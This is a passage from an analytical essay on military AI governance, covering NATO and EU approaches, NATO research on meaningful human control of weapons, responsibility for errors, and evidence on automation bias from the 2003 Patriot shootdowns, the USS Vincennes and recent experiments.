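The 23 countries that belong to both NATO and the EU also have EU projects to follow. These are mainly research, guidance and funding, because the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems. The most relevant document for testing is the European Defence Agency's white paper. Its contributors came from large arms companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, as well as from research institutes and defence ministries, and they describe it as "food for thought".

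NATO and the EU agree on most of the principles. The white paper lists NATO's six principles and the review board among the sources that developers should consider, and *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* aims to align the European Defence Agency's work with NATO's and avoid duplication. The white paper covers risk assessment, development methods and human factors in far more detail than any of NATO's public texts, and it proposes a European risk management framework for defence AI. The white paper is probably more useful than the six principles to a company looking for practical guidance.

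NATO and the EU differ more in their priorities. NATO mainly wants allied forces to be able to work together, whereas the EU also wants industrial capacity and control over critical technology. The GLOBSEC US Foundation warned in 2026 that the main danger was "unmanaged decoupling" rather than competition between these approaches. It means that the two might drift apart unplanned and leave allied forces less ready in a crisis. The foundation expects decisions in the next two to three years to determine whether this happens, and proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline.

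Decoupling could begin unintentionally, through ordinary technical choices. A Franco-German company might develop a drone with EU money, store its test results in a format that suits EU officials and train its software on European data. An American or British command system might then be unable to read the drone's confidence ratings for targets. Soldiers would discover the problem when they tried to fight together.

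The EU can pay companies to follow its rules, while NATO mostly coordinates what its members buy. A company that receives EU research funding is therefore likely to put the EU's requirements ahead of a voluntary NATO toolkit. The Council on Geostrategy's *Towards a 'Hercules hold'* notes that NATO lacks the EU's "financial firepower", and that EU funding comes with restrictions on non-EU countries. The simplest remedy would be for EU funding bodies to accept a NATO test report as evidence, and for NATO test centres to accept reports from EU projects. Countries that belong to both organisations could press for this in each.

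### Do the principles change anything?

Supporters of letting each country apply the common principles itself can point out that the allies would probably have reached no agreement otherwise. Every member had to consent, and the allies could not have agreed on when a person must approve an attack. The six principles at least gave them a common vocabulary, which the Innovation Fund and the European Defence Agency have since used.

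National governments can also act faster than NATO. By the end of 2026, NATO's certification standard was almost three years overdue, and several generations of AI models were released and replaced during that delay. If members had had to wait for the standard, they would have been forced to delay their AI projects or continue without any rules.

Democratic accountability is another argument for national checks, because a defence minister answers to a parliament and to national courts and a NATO board does not. National checks can also be stricter than they appear from outside. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life*, one contributor to the debate maintains that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are already "de facto mandatory". That is a fair reply to the claim that military AI has no rules, but it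 does not show that those rules follow NATO's principles or treat human control in the same way.

The opposing argument is that the principles mostly describe what members were already doing. The United States and, according to the strategy, some other allies had their own principles before NATO did. A government can interpret "appropriate" to suit its existing weapons, assess itself and ignore the board's advice. NATO does not appear to have named any weapon that a member altered or abandoned because of the principles. This is not conclusive, since governments rarely publicise such decisions, and countries without their own AI principles may have gained more from the common text. But after five years, supporters ought to have at least one good example of a weapon that the principles changed.

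American policy has since put the principles under more strain. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence research centre ICDS, says Europeans assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the agreed principles. It argues that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy in order to compete with China. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* makes the narrower criticism that the American AI plan of July 2025 calls for "secure and reliable" systems without defining either word.

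The United States has not renounced the six principles, and the 2023 Pentagon directive contains stricter testing rules than anything NATO has published. But European buyers have no NATO procedure for checking whether an American system still complies. They can demand test results in the purchase contract or refuse to buy, but each ministry has to negotiate for itself. A large customer such as Germany may get the data it asks for, but a small Baltic ministry that urgently needs air defences and has few AI engineers is in a much weaker position to insist.

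## How human control can be designed and measured

Since at least 2019, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which members and partner countries share defence research, has studied what a ministry should look for when checking how much control people have over a weapon. Its researchers treat control as something that people, machines and institutions produce together. It includes an off switch, the training of the person who might press it, and the orders on when to press it. A gun that is well controlled on one ship could therefore be badly controlled on another whose crew has less training or works among fishing boats.

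The research began with a small exploratory team from American, British, Dutch, German and Swedish institutes. A larger group, HFM-330, then spent four years on it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish give the group's working description of human control, which is that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system. This influence must be able to cause a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, immediately or later.

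The description requires only an ability, so a crew that could have stopped a gun but chose not to still counts as having been in control. It also uses "influence", a weaker word than "decide", and does not require anyone to approve each attack. This makes it closer to American and British policy than to the original idea of the campaign group Article 36, which was control over individual attacks. But the researchers do not make policy, and no ally has to adopt their description.

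### The six dimensions

The exploratory team divided human control into six dimensions:

- Freedom of choice: how many of the possible courses of action are open to the user.
- Power to change behaviour: whether the user can alter what the system does, either while it is running or by setting limits beforehand.
- Time: whether the user has long enough to take in information, decide and act.
- Understanding of the situation: whether the user's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice.
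- Understanding of the system: whether the user knows what state the system is in, how good its information is and why it recommends something.
- Ability to predict: whether the user can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances.

Each dimension varies by degree, and strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. For example, an officer who has an hour to study a target but cannot stop the attack has no control over it.

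Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into five parts: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to its task), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The STO's six dimensions leave out accountability, so they can show that an officer was able to prevent a mistake but not whether anyone will be held responsible for it.

### A ship facing a swarm

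Van Diggelen's *Meaningful Human Control* (2019), a talk at a NATO seminar, includes a scenario in which small boats approach a warship. Some are probably fishing boats and others fast attack craft, and there are probably drones in the air. The attackers are unpredictable and try to mislead the crew, who have little time and too much information.

Suppose the crew detects ten drones and ten boats six kilometres away. The drones fly at 50 metres per second and arrive in two minutes, while the boats travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in five.

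In the first arrangement, an officer must approve every shot. The officer formally has complete freedom of choice, but the screen may offer only "approve" and "reject", with no option to fire a warning shot. The officer can always prevent a shot by withholding approval, but an approval that comes too late won't save the ship. The worst problem is time, since judging ten drones in two minutes leaves 12 seconds for each and none for the boats. If the officer spends 30 seconds on one doubtful drone, the other nine get ten seconds each.

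The officer has current information about the situation, which might show that a boat has turned away, but few people could follow 20 contacts at once. To understand the system, the officer would need to know whether the software marked a boat as hostile because of its speed, its shape or something else, but there is hardly any time to find out. Prediction is easiest, because the officer only has to foresee the effect of one shot.

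In the second arrangement, the captain sets limits that morning. For 20 minutes after someone activates them, the ship's defences may fire by themselves at any drone that comes within three kilometres, and at any boat that comes within two kilometres at more than 30 knots. With hours to decide, the captain has more time to consult a lawyer and study the test results, and so can understand the system better. The captain also has more freedom of choice, and could keep the ship away from the fishing grounds. The captain's power covers targets, area and duration, but once the shooting starts the crew may be able to do little except shut everything down.

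The captain's understanding of the situation and ability to predict are much worse than the officer's. A fishing crew might race towards the warship to escape the attackers and so meet the description of an attack craft. If the attackers guessed the rule, they could approach slowly among the fishing boats.

Neither arrangement is better on all six dimensions. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends combining them in most cases. People should make as many of the moral decisions as possible in advance and keep the ability to adjust the plan at the last minute. On this ship, the defences could deal with the drones automatically while the officer approved every shot at a boat, since boats might have civilians aboard. The officer would then have 30 seconds for each boat, instead of the 18 left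 when the officer also has to approve every shot at a drone.

A similar restriction already applies to Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile gun made by Thales. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that crews use its autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain". For some weapons no such conditions exist, which amounts to a ban on them.

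### When, by whom and how

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of NATO STO's HFM-330, draws three distinctions that help describe arrangements like these.

Control can take place in real time, like the officer's approvals, or beforehand, like the captain's limits. Boardman and McNeish note that jamming, speed or the sheer number of systems can rule out real-time control.

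Control can also be single or distributed. A soldier steering one robot remotely has nearly sole control of it. On the ship, control is distributed among the captain, the officer, the engineers who built the software and the officials who approved it. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis in which there are 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack.

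Finally, control can be direct or indirect. Ordering a gun to cease fire is direct control. Choosing the pictures from which its software learns to recognise boats, or training its operators, is indirect. The control exercised by an engineer who selects those pictures is also distributed and prior, which is very different from what most people imagine when a minister promises human control. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policymakers need a careful classification of the ways people can control AI before they can write rules that anyone can act on.

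### Before, during and after use

Several frameworks spread control over a system's whole life, as British policy does. Boardman and McNeish consider one by the researcher Ilse Verdiesen and co-authors perhaps the most comprehensive. It combines three periods with three layers, and most of Boardman and McNeish's examples would apply to the ship:

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
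|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Humanitarian law, national policy, weapons review | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluating whether the policy worked |
| People and organisations | Training, dividing tasks between people and machines | Standard procedures, recording who is responsible | Analysing incidents, reporting misuse |
| Technology | Testing, checking the training data | Limits for the mission, watching for unexpected behaviour | Retraining the system on new data |

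The last column uses the word "control" loosely, because a review can only affect later attacks. But HFM-330's working description includes future effects, and a navy that never investigated its mistakes would gradually lose control of what its guns did.

HFM-330's own framework starts with law, policy and organisational culture, which influence everything else. It then follows a system through design, testing, training and mission planning, the mission and a debriefing. Design may have the greatest effect on people's role, because that is when engineers decide which tasks the machine will take over. For example, training cannot make up for a missing button that the officer needs to fire a warning shot. The stages also repeat. A ship that moves from open ocean to a crowded strait may need new tests, and possibly design changes, during an operation.

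The Center for War Studies' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) offers a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users.

### HFM-330's methods and bow-tie model

The STO released HFM-330's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report presents 17 methods for keeping systems under meaningful human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, these range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. HFM-330 stresses that no method works everywhere and wants the people affected to take part in the design from early on.

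To show how the methods fit together, the group uses a "holistic bow-tie model", named after the shape of its diagram. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) developed it with several members of the group in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model starts with a person using a machine and connects them to larger and larger systems, from organisations to societies to the global environment. It can draw attention to causes far from the weapon. For example, if a navy cuts training to save money, its officers will understand the guns less well, even though the guns have not changed. The model maps these connections but doesn't measure anything. In GovConExec's account, it extends to Earth and space, which is probably a broader scope than a procurement official needs.

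The group and its members have described some methods in enough detail to try out. HFM-330 itself used the six dimensions to draft requirements that a ministry could write into a contract. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project would fill in the bracketed part. A navy might require at least 20 seconds per boat, then put trained officers in a simulator and reject the system if they regularly got less. Another draft requirement is that people must be able to restrict a system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted actions.

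Van Diggelen and colleagues propose "team design patterns", simple diagrams that show who does what and when one team member hands work to another. In one pattern, a drone surveys an area at low altitude by itself until the person watching notices civilians. That person takes over and decides whether a thorough search is worth the loss of privacy. In another, someone sets a rule before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone is left to follow it. A third combines advance instructions with a human decision at the last moment. Drawing the pattern makes it easier to notice a bad handover, such as an alarm that returns control to an operator who has been busy elsewhere and has three seconds to react.

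In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a member of HFM-330, proposes an "advance control directive", an idea adapted from medicine. Patients use an advance care directive to record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would similarly record in advance what an autonomous system may do when it operates too fast, too slowly or in too large a swarm for people to follow. They would prepare for this in simulations, where engineers would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up an underwater drone's long and mostly uneventful patrol. Investigators could later compare the directive with what the system did.

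Other members worked on a method for revising a system throughout its life. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) connects governance, design, development and operation in four feedback loops. Its example is a military base in a city, where suicide bombers drive cars at the gate. The commander has installed rapid-fire guns, which shoot within a fixed zone when a guard gives the order. Space is so tight that the base's own staff sometimes enter the zone. If guards kept reporting this, the engineers might change the guns, or the army might change the rules for using them. Heijnen and colleagues complain that committees on military AI are often one-off exercises, with no regular way to learn from such reports.

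### Does prior control survive a change in the situation?

Prior control is easiest to defend when the machine has nothing left to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons: a guided torpedo that carries out a decision people made at launch, an intelligent mine that waits for a ship with a particular sound, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Somewhere along this range, the machine starts making the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that nobody can draw the boundary exactly and that experts have to judge each case.

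Suppose the captain of the warship has set its defences to shoot down any drone within three kilometres. Ten minutes after activation, a coastguard drone looking for a missing fisherman comes within that range. The defences shoot it down as instructed, but the captain never intended this. The captain had real control when setting the limits, but that control depended on the assumption that every nearby drone would be hostile, which is no longer true.

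HFM-330's draft requirements partly address this. Under them, a system must give people enough information to understand what is likely to happen while it acts unsupervised. The captain should therefore have asked who else flies drones in the area, and might have shortened the unsupervised period or excluded the coastguard's usual route. These steps would not help against an enemy who deliberately created a situation that nobody had planned for.

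Systems can also shut themselves down when conditions change. The University of York distinguishes between systems that can do this safely and systems that have to keep running. A surveillance drone that detects something unexpected can usually return to base. A ship's defences cannot safely switch off during an attack, so the crew needs much stronger evidence beforehand that the defences will work properly.

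The medical comparison also has limits. Patients who write an advance directive accept risks to themselves, and a doctor interprets it at the bedside, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk and a machine has to apply it. Devitt considers it an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for legal and ethical purposes. Boardman and McNeish think that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be difficult but necessary.

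Prior control should count as meaningful control for as long as the planners' important assumptions hold and a person or system can detect when they no longer do. The case for relying on it is strong for short missions in small, well-known areas, but much weaker for a vessel that patrols for weeks and identifies threats without human input.

### Can responsibility disappear among many people?

Pribetich worries about a division of responsibility that ethicists call the problem of many hands. Suppose one of the guns at the gate kills a member of staff. The guard gave the order, but the commander had put the guns in a cramped space, the manufacturer had tested them in an open one, and the ministry had accepted the tests; all four may have followed the rules.

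The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Heijnen and colleagues use. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. Under "tracing", an outcome must always be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. Good records would help with tracing, and Boardman and McNeish list recording who is responsible as one of the controls during deployment.

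But an investigation that finds one person can still blame the wrong one. The guard is usually the easiest to find, having been there and pressed the button. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which someone who never had the time or information to intervene takes the blame for a badly designed system. To be fair, investigators would have to ask what each person could have known and changed. The guard had only seconds to act, for example, while the commander had weeks to move the staff entrance. The six dimensions are a useful checklist for these questions.

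Some researchers think armed forces already have a better concept for sharing out responsibility. Devitt prefers the term "command", which keeps a commander answerable for a system without requiring constant direct control. In a later paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that meaningful human control is inadequate in military settings and stops armed forces from gaining the advantages of responsible AI.

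Command makes it clearer who answers for an attack, but it doesn't ensure that this person had a real choice. By Devitt's own account, people are morally responsible only if they could reasonably foresee the consequences of their decision. A commander whose weapon did something unforeseeable might be legally answerable without deserving moral blame, and in that case nobody might deserve it. Replacing the word "control" with "command" doesn't solve this problem, so commanders still need predictable weapons.

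Connected systems widen the gap. A radar, a program that ranks targets and a gun may each have a capable supervisor, yet together produce an attack that none of the supervisors expected. Boardman and McNeish consider this one of the most important unsolved problems, because people can control every part and still lose control of the combination.

### Measuring whether control is meaningful

Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest three measures of human control for laboratory tests. The first is whether people feel in control, which researchers can assess with questionnaires and interviews. The second, "moral ability", is whether they had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decisions. The third is whether they still find the team's decisions ethically appropriate afterwards.

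The researchers tested part of this with eight soldiers in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a fictional town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats, and worked with unarmed robot dogs. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell friend from foe. Several considered human control important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robots' actions. In response, the researchers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested relying more on prior control.

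An early simulation with eight soldiers cannot show that a system is safe, and this one was mainly meant to improve the design. The soldiers' feelings of control are also weak evidence on their own. An officer can feel in control because the software is usually right, then fail to notice when it is wrong.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experimental procedure that researchers on partly automated cars have used to try to connect people's sense of control with their behaviour. Researchers choose objective measures that they expect to be related to the sense of control, collect data on both, and revise the measures if participants' comments show that something was missed. For the ship, they could compare an officer's confidence with how often that officer correctly predicted the guns' next action.

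The driving study also advises researchers to choose automation that supports meaningful control, because otherwise they may only measure how people cope without it. That advice suits a study of drivers, but an armed force has to find out whether a manufacturer's system supports control, so it needs a test that fails systems that don't.

A test for the warship could include simulated attacks in which the software wrongly marks some fishing boats as hostile. Observers would record how many of the software's mistakes the officer stopped, how long each decision took and whether the officer could explain it. They could also test the captain's limits by introducing coastguard drones and fleeing fishermen that the captain had not been told about. These tests would produce a number for most of the six dimensions.

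It would not show which number is good enough. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) says it is still unclear how to turn the concept into requirements that engineers can implement and verify, and the summary of a NATO STO symposium calls for robust ways to measure it. Better experiments would help with both. But whether an officer who stops nine wrong attacks out of ten has meaningful control also depends on how many deaths a government is willing to risk. HFM-330 was probably right to leave the bracketed values in its draft requirements for others to fill in, but until governments do, two allies can use the same six dimensions and approve quite different weapons.

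### Bryson's case for human-centred control

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, is more optimistic. Bryson's *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026) is a chapter in *Clicking the Pause*, a volume on transatlantic cooperation in NATO's Science for Peace and Security Series. It aims to help the United States, the EU and other allies work together by explaining the strengths of the American and European approaches. According to the Hertie School's summary of the same title (2026), the chapter also discusses recent apparent failures of control. It concludes that the governance of AI in international security must follow ethical rules, and that humans must create and safeguard those rules.

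In an earlier chapter, Bryson and Theodorou argue that human-centred AI is necessary for society's long-term stability. They think it is possible because people already understand the legal and technical problems fairly well and can solve them through engineering. In their view, the difficulty is finding the social and political will to hold people accountable for the AI they make and use.

This argument is persuasive for much of what HFM-330 recommends. Engineers know how to record an order, restrict a drone to an area or log a software update, so when nobody can establish who approved an attack, the most likely explanation is that nobody required a record. The argument is less persuasive for weapons that learn or that interact with many others, because their behaviour can be hard to predict even for people determined to take responsibility. Bryson could reply that governments can choose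 not to use such weapons, which is again a question of political will.

Bryson also writes that NATO includes more than one "electoral autocracy", a state that holds elections but lacks many of the other checks of a democracy, and discusses working with such allies. This matters for weapons too if control depends on institutions as well as machines. Two allies could buy the same drone, with the same limits and off switch, but only one might have a court or parliament able to find out why the drone attacked a fishing boat.

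## Whether human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

Every allied position depends on people being able to notice and correct a machine's mistakes in time. The American directive relies on operators to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and NATO's governability principle relies on people to detect unintended effects. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gives reasons to doubt that they can. People with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

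### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the soldiers were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display wrongly showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

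The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The aircraft's friend-or-foe system had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

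The soldiers could have prevented the attack, but they had hardly any information indicating that they should. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have been enough. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms.

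On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing the pilot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified an air-defence coordination centre, which then made the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly and that air-defence units shared too little data. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. In 30 days Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would then have mistaken friendly aircraft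 for missiles almost a third of the time, even though the system was right about 99.99% of flights.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) draws on data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, so readers can compare what the machine recorded with what people reported.

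The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar detected the aircraft, which had just left an airport that the Iranian military also used. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds later. Captain Rogers heard about the aircraft roughly four minutes before that decision and, by one reviewing general's estimate, had less than a minute to make it.

The first important mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. An operator's console briefly showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The console kept querying the area around the airport unless the operator adjusted it by hand, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. Aegis recorded only the code that the control tower had assigned to the airliner.

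Another operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as if to attack. The tapes show that it was climbing steadily, and the operator's own screen would have shown this too. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without looking at the screen in front of him. The large displays the senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time, and the captain was concentrating on the gunboats. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

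The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal, but Admiral Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. The crew trusted one another's reports over accurate data that anyone could have checked in a second or two, so their error was not automation bias.

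It is not a good example of algorithm aversion either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use it as one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But according to Crowe's review, Aegis was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft, and left that judgment to people. Aegis reported the altitude correctly, but its designers had made the altitude easy to overlook.

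### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive.) Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly or heavily obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

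How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be riskier than none, but these figures measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes, because some of the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier trials, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong,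 cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. The civilians may have been guessing, which would give them good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier than the cadets, and most were not American.

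Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice, even those in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets should have had about 524 such easy rounds, and the analysis covers 516.

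The results carry over only partly to trained crews. Cadets are future officers, but they took a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points and were in no danger. A Patriot crew knows its equipment far better and has to cope with fatigue and fear. The experiment also couldn't test whether people overlook a danger when the machine gives no alert.

Two experiments suggest that human supervisors may not reliably catch a machine's mistakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct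 its errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. That task was not military, but the same problem could easily arise with a targeting screen if approving a target took one click and rejecting it required filling in a form.

Language models may make the problem worse because the fluent reasons they give for their advice make it seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The safety report also cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested. An intelligence officer who drafted a target assessment this way might come to agree with the chatbot and then be a poor judge of its work. None of these studies tested this on military staff.

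People do not defer to machines on everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. Their accounts are weak evidence, because people may not know what influenced them. The study also concerned moral advice rather than factual reports. An officer might refuse to let a program decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable, but still believe it when it reports that there are no civilians in a building.

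### How many errors get through

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10% are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct proposals. Sixty of the 100 wrong targets pass, along with 855 of the 900 correct ones, so 6.6% of the approved targets are wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the catch rate:

| Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
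|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.6% |
| 40% | 60 | 6.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who catches no errors is slightly worse than no reviewer, because 5% of the correct proposals are still wasted. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors still approves 20 wrong attacks, each of which could kill people.

In the West Point study, cadets followed wrong AI advice only 8% of the time, but they had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they had a guide to the right features. A reviewer of target proposals normally sees the machine's answer first and may have no independent way to check it, so the study does not show that military reviewers would catch 92% of errors.

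A more accurate program helps less if people check its work less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers halve the program's error rate to 5%, but the reviewer then catches only 20% of the errors instead of 40%. Forty wrong targets now pass, down from 60. But if the enemy changes its camouflage and the error rate returns to 10%, a reviewer who still catches only 20% will let 80 through.

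### How well the remedies work

The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, but they chose to attend the academy and it selected them, so training may not be the reason. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made the mistake once Kahn and colleagues controlled for the other differences. A short introductory course might backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge rely on AI the most.

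What the training teaches also matters. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained. But according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles. Exercises with many false alarms would be a sensible response, though none of these studies measured how much they would help.

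Displaying a system's uncertainty changes how people behave, at least if they have some training. In the aircraft experiments, researchers told participants either that their adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way, whether the adviser was a person or a program. The young civilians hardly reacted, at 11.7% and 11.4%. But the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both labels, so the experiments cannot show that such warnings help people catch errors. A warning about the whole system might not have helped the Patriot crew much either, because they needed to know that this particular track could be an aircraft.

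Independent second checks appear to work best in theory. If two reviewers each catch 40% of the errors independently, 36 wrong targets pass instead of 60, and 4.2% of the approved targets are wrong. However, the two reviewers also reject 88 correct proposals instead of 45. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, 54 wrong targets pass, only six fewer than with one reviewer.

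The accidents show how easily checks stop being independent. The coordination centre repeated the battery's mistake about the F/A-18, and the adviser on the Vincennes repeated a colleague's. Even an independent opinion is useful only if it reaches the person about to fire. The captain of the USS Sides, another American warship about 18 miles away, judged the airliner no threat, partly because of how far from the Sides it would pass and partly because it gave off no radar signals. Two of the Sides' crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims and recalled telling a superior, who did not remember hearing this.

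Explanations of a machine's output have the weakest support. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs work best when they prompt people to question an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO symposium, Chiou and Lee argue that more information is not enough to give people the right level of trust, and that too much can tire them and tempt them to leave the work to the machine. They report no measured effects, but their argument fits the Vincennes, where the crew had plenty of data and missed the one number that showed they were wrong. Crowe suggested looking at ways for the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A reviewer can check a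 fact like that at a glance, which probably helps more than a written explanation.

### When less human intervention may be safer

People introduce errors as well as catching them, so some tasks may be safer if people intervene less. Missile defence is the strongest example. If 100 missiles are approaching and an operator mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct warnings, five get through. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy attacks would require a largely automatic system, and it rated Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Eight of the nine interceptions clearly worked and the ninth probably did.

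Automatic fire depends on limits that people set beforehand. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that a ship's automatic guns will also destroy a friendly target that fits those limits.

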